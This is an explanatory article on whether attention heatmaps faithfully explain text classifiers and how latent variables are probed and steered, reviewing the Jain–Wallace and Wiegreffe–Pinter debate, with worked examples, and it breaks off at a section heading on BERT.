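# Attention weights as explanations and the physical meaning of latent variables in neural networks

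## How attention weights and latent variables are computed, and what would make them explanations

Attention weights and latent variables are numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. The network is a function with many parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so anyone who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer has to look for clues in the numbers it computes. Attention weights seem to show which parts of the input mattered, and latent variables in networks trained on physical data often seem to represent real quantities such as speed or mass. Both readings are natural, but either can be wrong, and the way the numbers are computed explains much of why.

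### Attention

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position. Attention moves information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built around this operation and is now the standard design for language models.

The computation starts by multiplying the hidden state at each position by three matrices learned in training. The products are three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value vector. To update position i, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position j, which gives one score per position. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, d, because very large scores would make training stall. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention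 weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1. The output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

This example updates the position of "dragged" in "the film dragged", using an invented query, (2, 0, 1, 1), and the invented keys and values below. The query has d = 4 components, so each score is divided by √d = 2.

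| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| film | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| dragged | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.96) |

Adding the last column gives the output, (0.76, 1.05). Each word's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector. A heatmap of the weights would colour "film" darkest, but "dragged" adds more to the output because its value vector is four times as long as that of "film".

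Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which repeat this computation in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues' smaller model has eight heads in each layer and six layers in the part that reads the input. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that part computes 48 tables of 20 by 20, or 19,200 attention weights. Any single picture of "the attention" is therefore a selection or an average of these weights. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), for example, averages over the heads in each layer for simplicity.

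Layers also change what a position stands for. A transformer layer adds the output of its attention heads to the hidden state that was already there, then adds the output of a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

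After one layer, the hidden state at "dragged" also holds information from "film", and the next layer computes its queries, keys and value vectors from these mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema estimate the mixing roughly by counting half of each new hidden state as coming from the old one and half as coming through attention. By that rule, the hidden state at "dragged" is now about 62% "dragged", 34% "film" and 4% "the". If a head in the second layer puts a weight of 0.9 on this position, roughly 0.3 (0.9 × 0.34) goes to "film". The percentages are only indicative, because the rule ignores the lengths of the value vectors and the effect of the MLP. Even so, the error in drawing attention as lines between words is clear enough, because the lines connect mixtures of words, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019).

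Models that generate text from left to right limit the mixing by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The hidden state at "film" can therefore hold information from the earlier word "the" but not from the later word "dragged".

Older text classifiers have the same difficulty even with only one attention step. Many use a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, at each word. A bidirectional network does this in both directions, so the hidden state at each word depends on the whole sentence. Attention then assigns one weight to each hidden state, and the classifier's prediction is based on the weighted sum. Each weight therefore applies to a word in its context, not to the word alone. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that a reader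 of a heatmap of these weights has to assume that the weight at position t faithfully measures how much the input word at t mattered to the decision.

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable, and they showed examples of attention heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

### Latent variables

A latent variable is an internal number that the network computes without a training label specifying its value. The clearest case is a network with a narrow middle layer, where an encoder reduces many observations to a few numbers and a decoder must produce its answer from those numbers alone.

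In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) modeled SciNet, a network of this kind, on how a physicist works. Their example is a particle moving at constant speed. Suppose the encoder receives the positions 3, 5 and 7 at times 0, 1 and 2. It could compress them into two latent variables, the initial position 3 and the speed 2. The decoder then receives these two numbers and a question, such as where the particle will be at time 10, and should output 3 + 2 × 10 = 23.

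The network is trained on sets of observations, questions and correct answers. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce errors in the answers. The data has no labels for speed and doesn't specify what the encoder's two outputs should be. This makes the method attractive, because a network that learns to represent speed without such labels has arguably found something about the motion. It also means that the researcher decides to call an output "speed" only after training.

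SciNet's latent variables depend on the questions it has to answer as much as on the observations. An autoencoder, the most common encoder-decoder network, has to reproduce its input, so its latent variables must describe everything in that input. SciNet's latent variables only need to hold the information required to answer the questions. For example, if every question were about how far the particle travels in a given time, the latent variables could omit its initial position without any loss of accuracy.

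Most large models lack such a narrow middle. Their hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A direction in the hidden state can serve as a latent variable instead. A direction φ is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state h, and the dot product φ · h measures how far h extends along it. With h = (3, 1) and φ = (0.6, 0.8), the value is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and it changes with the input, as an encoder's output does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts that researchers have located as directions in language models.

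Researchers have not settled how widely this picture applies. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite representations that no single direction captures. They add that a direction that works may be only one of several structures in the model that represent the same concept.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. To show the difference, they imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and so make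 better decisions. The highlights are useful, and those on content words are plausible, but none are faithful, because they were picked at random and had no part in producing the answer.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement altogether for this purpose, because a person who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. That leaves indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results on different models and tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model will be faithful in every case, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, stated for a given task or kind of input. *Is Attention Explanation?*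 (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the argument over attention heatmaps that began in 2019, much of which is about which of these tests a heatmap should pass.

The distinction also applies to latent variables. Anyone who has taken a physics course will find "this number is the speed" a very plausible label, but its familiarity is not evidence of how the decoder uses the number.

### Three measures of an input's importance

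To test an attention weight as a measure of importance, one needs some other measure to hold it against. Three are common.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Leave-one-out removes a single input and records the change in the output. Abnar and Zuidema use a version called blank-out, which replaces one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measures how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. Ablation is the more general term for removing or blanking an input, a group of inputs, or an internal part of the network.

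These measures can disagree about the same model on the same sentence. For example, a model might represent each word in the review "dull, dreary" by one number for how negative it is, with 1.0 for "dull" and 0.9 for "dreary". The model outputs the larger number, 1.0. Removing a word sets its number to 0.

| Measure | "dull" | "dreary" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 | – |
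| Ablation of the group | – | – | 1.0 |

The gradient attributes the output entirely to "dull", because any small change in that word's number changes the output by the same amount. Leave-one-out gives "dull" almost no importance, because the output depends on "dreary" once "dull" is removed. Neither measure gives "dreary" any importance, although it is the only reason that removing "dull" has so little effect. Removing both words reduces the score to zero.

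The three measures differ here because they answer different questions and the two words can substitute for each other, not because any of the measures is mistaken. A heatmap scores each word separately, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. When that assumption fails, a poor match between attention weights and leave-one-out may reflect the limits of leave-one-out as much as those of attention. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that different attribution methods (their term for techniques that score inputs by influence) can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. A test in which several measures agree is stronger evidence than a test against any one of them.

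### Three questions about a latent variable

Suppose someone claims that a latent variable in a trained network is the speed of a particle.

*Can the quantity be read from it?* The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear regression or linear classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from hidden states. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The network under study stays fixed. Researchers run it on many examples, record the hidden state h each time, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

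ŷ = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true speed y. They then score the probe, preferably on examples it was not fitted to, with R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the true values. If the true speeds are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe outputs 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8, the squared errors sum to 0.08, the squared distances from the mean sum to 2, and R² is 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0.

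A high R² does not by itself show that the network computes the particle's speed. The speed is the position at time 1 minus the position at time 0, so a linear probe would score 1 on the raw observations, and equally on any layer that passes those positions along. Probes can also succeed on the hidden states of untrained networks, which is why Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, discusses such networks as a baseline. Another control is to shuffle the labels and measure how well the probe can still fit them. Nonlinear probes need these checks even more, since they can do some of the computation themselves.

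Belinkov's central criticism is that a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe is trained separately from the original network, and a hidden state may carry information that no later layer uses, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

One intervention is steering, which means adding a chosen direction v to the hidden state while the model runs, with a number α to set the strength:

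h̃ = h + αv

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) get the direction from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on both, record the hidden states at one layer, subtract one set from the other and multiply the difference by a constant. They then add the result at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The direction found by a probe can also serve as v.

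In physics, the expected effect can be calculated exactly. If SciNet's second latent variable is the speed, raising it from 2 to 3 should move the predicted position at time 10 from 23 to 33. This is a much stricter test than checking whether a text has become more affectionate. However, Barez and colleagues caution that adding a direction can disturb several things at once, or produce the expected output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The opposite intervention, ablation, removes the direction from the hidden state. If the output changes, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, but an unchanged output proves little because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

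*Could another variable have served equally well?* For the earlier particle with initial position 3 and speed 2, a second network might store their sum, 5, and their difference, 1, so that neither latent variable is the speed. Its decoder can recover the speed as half of 5 − 1 and the initial position as half of 5 + 1, so it also outputs 23 and is just as accurate on every other question.

A linear probe on the pair would still recover the speed with an R² of 1. Steering can show whether a single latent variable represents the speed, provided one checks the size of the effect. Raising the first variable by 1 adds a half to both the speed and the initial position, which moves the prediction to 28.5, whereas raising only the speed by 1 would move it to 33. Raising the first variable by 1 and lowering the second by 1 does give 33. So this network has a direction for speed, but neither variable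 represents speed on its own.

We cannot choose between the two networks on accuracy alone. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for a good set of latent variables are "a choice we have to make", not a property of the physical system. They choose, for example, to use as few latent variables as possible and to require that these be statistically independent, because they reason that physically meaningful parameters can vary separately. A latent variable is identifiable if data and assumptions of this kind are enough to fix it uniquely, up to changes such as relabelling or rescaling.

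The training data can also leave a latent variable's meaning ambiguous. If every ball in a dataset is solid and made of the same steel, mass is proportional to volume, so a latent variable that tracks one also tracks the other. Probing and steering on those balls would support the label "volume" as well as the label "mass". Distinguishing the two would require a ball with a different average density, such as a hollow one.

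## Text classifiers: the dispute over attention heatmaps

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In the late 2010s, many of these classifiers ended in a single attention step. Researchers often shaded each word in a text by its attention weight and took the darkest words to account for the label. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

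Their main model was a BiLSTM, a common type of bidirectional recurrent network. It computes a probability from the hidden states h_t and their attention weights a_t:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t a_t h_t)

Here θ is a learned list of numbers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden states also serve as the value vectors. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler encoder that computes each hidden state from its own word alone, so information from different words isn't combined before the attention step.

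Seven of Jain and Wallace's datasets have two labels. On SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews, 179 words on average), the model decides whether a film review is positive. Three others involve deciding whether a tweet mentions a drug's side effects, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey, and whether an AG News article is about business or world affairs. The last two use hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each, one to determine whether a patient has diabetes and the other whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering, on CNN articles and the toy stories in bAbI, and used SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

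### Agreement with other measures of importance

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives mean values, with a range where the means differ between labels or between versions of a task.

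| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
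| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The mean correlation with gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the encoder that does not mix words. Both ends of the higher range come from question answering. On the seven classification datasets alone, the non-mixing encoder's range is 0.65 to 0.81, still well above the BiLSTM's highest value.

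Jain and Wallace acknowledged that Kendall's τ has a weakness here. Long documents contain many words that hardly matter, and the nearly arbitrary order of these words in any ranking lowers τ. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either, except on SNLI. It should also lower the scores of the non-mixing encoder, which processed the same documents. Jain and Wallace suspected that the weaker agreement arose because the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from different words. They left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words and badly on the rest.

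### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models but kept the hidden states the same. In one experiment, they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had held most of the weight. But shuffling changed the prediction a lot for texts labelled positive for diabetes, probably because a few words nearly determine the diagnosis.

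In the other experiment, they searched for attention weights for each text that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

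### Why alternatives are easy to find

The result is less surprising once one writes out what a two-label classifier does with its weights. Since θ multiplies a sum, it can equally well multiply each term:

θ · Σ_t a_t h_t = Σ_t a_t s_t, where s_t = θ · h_t

Each word thus contributes a single number, s_t, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. Suppose a text has three words with the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an average of 1, so the prediction is the same even though the two heatmaps highlight no word in common. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but the positive weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) also both give 1.

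Brunner and colleagues proved a general version for transformers. Take an attention head that averages over n positions, with value vectors of length d, and stack the value vectors as the rows of a matrix T. With weights a, the head's output is aT. Adding a change c to the weights leaves the output as it was whenever

cT = 0

This is d equations in n unknowns, so when n is greater than d there are at least n − d independent solutions. The solutions form the (left) null space of T. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of c must sum to 0, which adds one equation and leaves at least n − d − 1 independent solutions. The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so we can always add a small enough multiple of c without making any weight negative. In the three-word example, c = (0.5, −1, 0.5) meets these conditions because its entries sum to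 0 and 0.5 × 0 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has value vectors of length 64 in each attention head. On a text of 512 tokens, each row of attention weights can therefore change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the head's output. A two-label classifier constrains the weights even less, because only one number per word affects its prediction. For an IMDB review of 179 words, there are at least 177 such directions.

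The proof shows that infinitely many alternatives exist whenever the text is long enough, but not that any of them differ much from the original weights. If a change requires shrinking a weight that is already near zero, the change can only be tiny. Jain and Wallace's search, however, found very different alternatives for many actual texts.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a fix called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) then become (0, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the same output of 1. The result is unique, but the numbers no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they are hard to read as shares of importance. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) use a different subtraction that preserves the sum, and they argue that its results are never negative. But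 with the same values 0, 1 and 2 and the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their method gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

### The exclusivity argument

Jain and Wallace used these alternatives to argue against heatmaps. Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs:

1. A heatmap explains a prediction faithfully only if the high weights on certain words led the model to make it.
2. If those high weights led to the prediction, moving the weight to quite different words would have changed it.
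3. For many texts, one can move the weight to quite different words and the prediction hardly changes.
4. So for those texts the heatmap is not a faithful explanation.

Critics call this the exclusivity argument because it requires that no other set of weights could have produced the same prediction. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to two of the premises.

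Their objection to premise 3 is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. A trained component computes them from the hidden states, and training adjusts that component together with everything else. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and picked new weights by hand, separately for every text. They never showed that any trained model would produce those weights, and had already conceded that the attention component might rate them as unlikely. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, make the related point that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, since the model never outputs them. Under the definition in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), an alternative counts against the uniqueness of a head's weights only if the head could compute it.

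How much this experiment undermines attention heatmaps as explanations depends on what we take it to show. Setting attention weights by hand and observing the output is an ordinary intervention, like ablation. It shows that, given these hidden states, the prediction barely depends on where the weight falls. But we would want a second working classifier that produces the other heatmap before speaking of rival explanations, and the experiment doesn't establish that one exists.

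Against premise 2, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". A review may contain several negative sentences, any of which is enough for a negative label. Moving the attention weight from one to another then doesn't change the prediction, even though the original heatmap highlighted real evidence for it. The same is true of "dull, dreary", where either word can stand in for the other. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this difficulty and answered that a model with several sufficient reasons should highlight all of them, though they granted that others might not require this.

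The objection works for a review with two damning sentences, but it does not help much with "waste" and "was", because nobody would give "was" as a second reason to call a review negative. The hidden state at "was" probably already encodes the negative sentiment from elsewhere in the review. If so, a heatmap that assigns the weight to the single word "was" would be misleading, even if premise 2 is false as a general rule.

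### Four tests of learned weights

Besides raising objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-label datasets, using the same kind of BiLSTM. They scored the classifiers by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of truly positive texts that it finds.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They fixed all the weights in a text to be equal and retrained the model. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. SST was borderline, falling from 0.831 to 0.822. The losses were larger on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), Anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). If equal weights do as well as learned ones, changing the learned ones is unlikely to affect the prediction, so Wiegreffe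 and Pinter set aside AG News and the baseball and hockey posts. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on the baseball and hockey posts.

Their next test measured how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained the model eight times from different random starting values and compared the weights. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On the texts without diabetes, changing the starting values alone produced very different weights, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less remarkable. But it also means that even if each of the eight heatmaps is faithful to its own model, none of them is a general account of which words in the summary matter.

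For the third test they built a much simpler classifier, which processes every word on its own and has no access to the neighbouring words. They forced it to combine the words using weights taken from elsewhere. If the BiLSTM's attention weights mark informative words, they should help this simpler model too. The fourth test supplied a competitor. Here Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimised

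difference in prediction − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how strongly to favour different weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to work with one set of parameters for all texts. They then gave the adversary's weights to the simple model as well. The table shows the simple model's F1 under each source of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
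|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights beat equal weights on every dataset, scoring 0.753 against 0.404 on Diabetes. They also beat the weights that the simple model learned. The original weights therefore carry information about individual words that a different model can use, which means they are not arbitrary.

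On IMDB and SST the adversary's weights are worse than treating all words alike, but the adversary was a good classifier. On IMDB it scored an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, although its weights were an average distance of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from this contrast that the adversary's weights are not an equal substitute for the original ones. But the contrast also supports Jain and Wallace, because a trained classifier with one set of parameters for all texts matches the original's accuracy while putting its weight on positions whose own words are poor guides to the label. Presumably the BiLSTM has moved the useful information into the hidden states at those positions. A user who had only this model's heatmaps could not tell from its accuracy that the highlighted words were poor guides. The Diabetes comparison is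 less clean because that adversary was a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 of 0.690 against 0.775.

Anemia is an exception, because the simple model did just as well with the adversary's weights as with the originals (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most examples in this dataset are positive, and that such medical summaries tend to contain a few telling words that an adversary cannot easily avoid. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the originals than on the other datasets, at an average distance of about 0.58. That may explain the result, but 0.58 is not much less than the 0.615 on IMDB, where the outcome was very different.

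The simple model tests whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, which is not quite the same as testing whether those words drove the BiLSTM's own prediction.

The two sides disagree less about how easily attention weights can be changed than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries on all four datasets that, with suitable values of λ, kept the original accuracy while their attention weights lay at an average distance of more than 0.4 from the original ones. They accepted that this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but found that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search exaggerates the effect considerably. In one IMDB review, that search moved all the weight to a single word, whereas the trained adversary spread it over several.

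### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, directly measured what happens when a highly weighted item is removed, which neither set of experiments above does. Working at the attention layer, they set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and recomputed the prediction. This is a lenient test of attention because it checks only whether a high weight marks an important hidden state, not whether that hidden state still represents its word.

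Serrano and Smith used four datasets, each with five or ten possible labels. The labels were topics for questions on Yahoo Answers, and ratings for films, Amazon products and businesses on Yelp. Some of their models applied attention to all the words at once. Others applied it to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these models they tested only the weights on sentences.

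Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the change was often close to zero. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, changed predicted label when the top sentence was removed but not when a random one was. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the label. This is partly because many documents repeat their evidence, so removing one sentence leaves the same evidence elsewhere in the text.

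Serrano and Smith therefore removed items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient (how fast the model's score for its chosen label changes with each attention weight), and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight. Attention often beat the random ranking, but in many cases it did much worse than the gradient. For every model whose encoder mixes words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Often the label changed only after they had removed a large part of the text, including many items with tiny weights.

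The label changed much sooner in models whose encoders mix each word only with its close neighbours than in models with recurrent encoders, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. These results fit Jain and Wallace's correlations. Serrano and Smith used a different test on mostly different data, so the agreement between the two papers is the best evidence in the dispute that mixing is a large part of the problem.

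Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, later found a similar pattern when they removed the words from the input itself. They tested two recurrent encoders (an LSTM and a GRU), BERT with an extra attention layer on top, a CNN (which mixes nearby words), and an MLP (which does not mix words). Their figures are averages over five datasets.

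| Encoder | Texts whose label changes without the top-weighted word | Share of words removed before the label changes, by attention | Same, by attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GRU | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| CNN | 9.3% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| MLP | 8.0% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

They also tried to fix the problem by giving every word in the vocabulary a learned score that does not depend on context, and multiplying each weighted hidden state by its word's score. The simplest version reduced the share of words to remove under the combined ranking from 0.52 to 0.29 for BERT and from 0.44 to 0.20 for the LSTM, with little change in accuracy. The ranking by attention alone improved much less, to 0.46 for BERT and 0.48 for the LSTM. So the change mostly helps a method that already uses gradients, and does not fix the plain heatmap.

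### What people get from a heatmap

A heatmap that fails these tests might still be useful to people. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested this on 180 people with no background in machine learning, using a classifier that identified bird species from images instead of a text classifier. The "attention" in the title refers to five methods that shade the regions of an image according to their influence on the label. None of them uses the kind of attention weights discussed here, so the study is relevant to heatmaps as a way of presenting importance but not to the question of faithfulness.

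The participants first saw a series of images with the classifier's predictions. Each group also saw explanations produced by a different method, except for one group that saw none. They then judged which images the classifier would get right. The groups with heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. People did better with explanations that named a concept, such as stripes, or described what would have to change in the image for the classifier to choose another label. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the other kinds of explanation between 6.1 and 7.4. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps, but the difference in ratings is large.

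People judge attention heatmaps on text more favorably. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Vashishth and colleagues in which people judged whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 texts were relevant to the prediction, and largely agreed with one another. In another experiment, by Sen and colleagues, the attention weights of bidirectional recurrent networks matched the words that people had highlighted fairly well. These findings concern only plausibility. Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to give very little weight to words on which its predictions still depend.

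### Which claims held up

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing, and the erasure tests agree with those results. Researchers have had more doubts about what a low correlation proves. Neely and colleagues, whose work Bibal and colleagues summarise, compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. They concluded that agreement with other methods is a poor way to judge an explanation method. This weakens conclusions drawn from a low correlation, but not the erasure results, which count changed predictions instead of comparing rankings.

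The claim in Jain and Wallace's title is too broad to hold as a general rule. Their own non-mixing encoder and diabetes texts are exceptions, and the exclusivity argument depends on a premise that is false whenever a text contains several sufficient reasons for its label. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed a narrower claim with trained models, that a heatmap in a recurrent classifier is not the one true account of how the words led to the label, because an equally accurate classifier may produce a very different heatmap.

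On the other side, Wiegreffe and Pinter established that learned weights carry information about words, and that a fair test has to compare them with equal weights, with retrained models and with alternatives that a model can produce. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) later stressed that the answer varies greatly with the task and the dataset, and warned against applying one verdict to every case. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found a difference between tasks with a single text and tasks that relate two texts. With a single text, attention in a recurrent classifier works much like a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through. With two texts, as in translation or SNLI, altering the learned weights significantly reduces performance, and the weights correlate better with other measures of importance.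 But Jain and Wallace's SNLI correlations with gradients, at 0.36 to 0.42, are no higher than those for single texts, so this division isn't clean either.

Transformers have replaced these classifiers, which had one or two attention steps, in most language processing. Even Chrysostomou and Aletras, who used BERT, tested only the layer they had added on top and left the attention inside BERT for later work. The figures in this dispute therefore do not apply to current language models, which need their own tests. However, transformers also mix information between words, their attention weights can also be changed without changing the output, and their heatmaps also leave out the size of the value vectors.

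## BERT's separator token: a large weight with a small contribution

BERT's input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage. Neither token stands for a word. Yet Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that many of BERT's 144 attention heads put most of their weight on the separators. They ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10 of 12, the two separators received over half of all the attention weight. If the weight had been spread evenly, they would have received about a sixty-fourth.

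Training BERT further on a specific task doesn't remove the problem. A BERT classifier bases its answer on the last hidden state of the classification token, so the weights at that position are the natural ones to plot in a heatmap. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), the largest of these weights falls on the separator for most tasks, and on punctuation for the rest.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and finds the right verb 86.8% of the time, but from words that aren't nouns, it mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured how fast BERT's training loss changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where the weights on the separator become large, the loss hardly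 depends on them. They doubted that the separator collects information about the passage for other heads to use, because heads would then have to attend to the whole passage from the separator's position. From there, heads put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves.

### Weight times vector length

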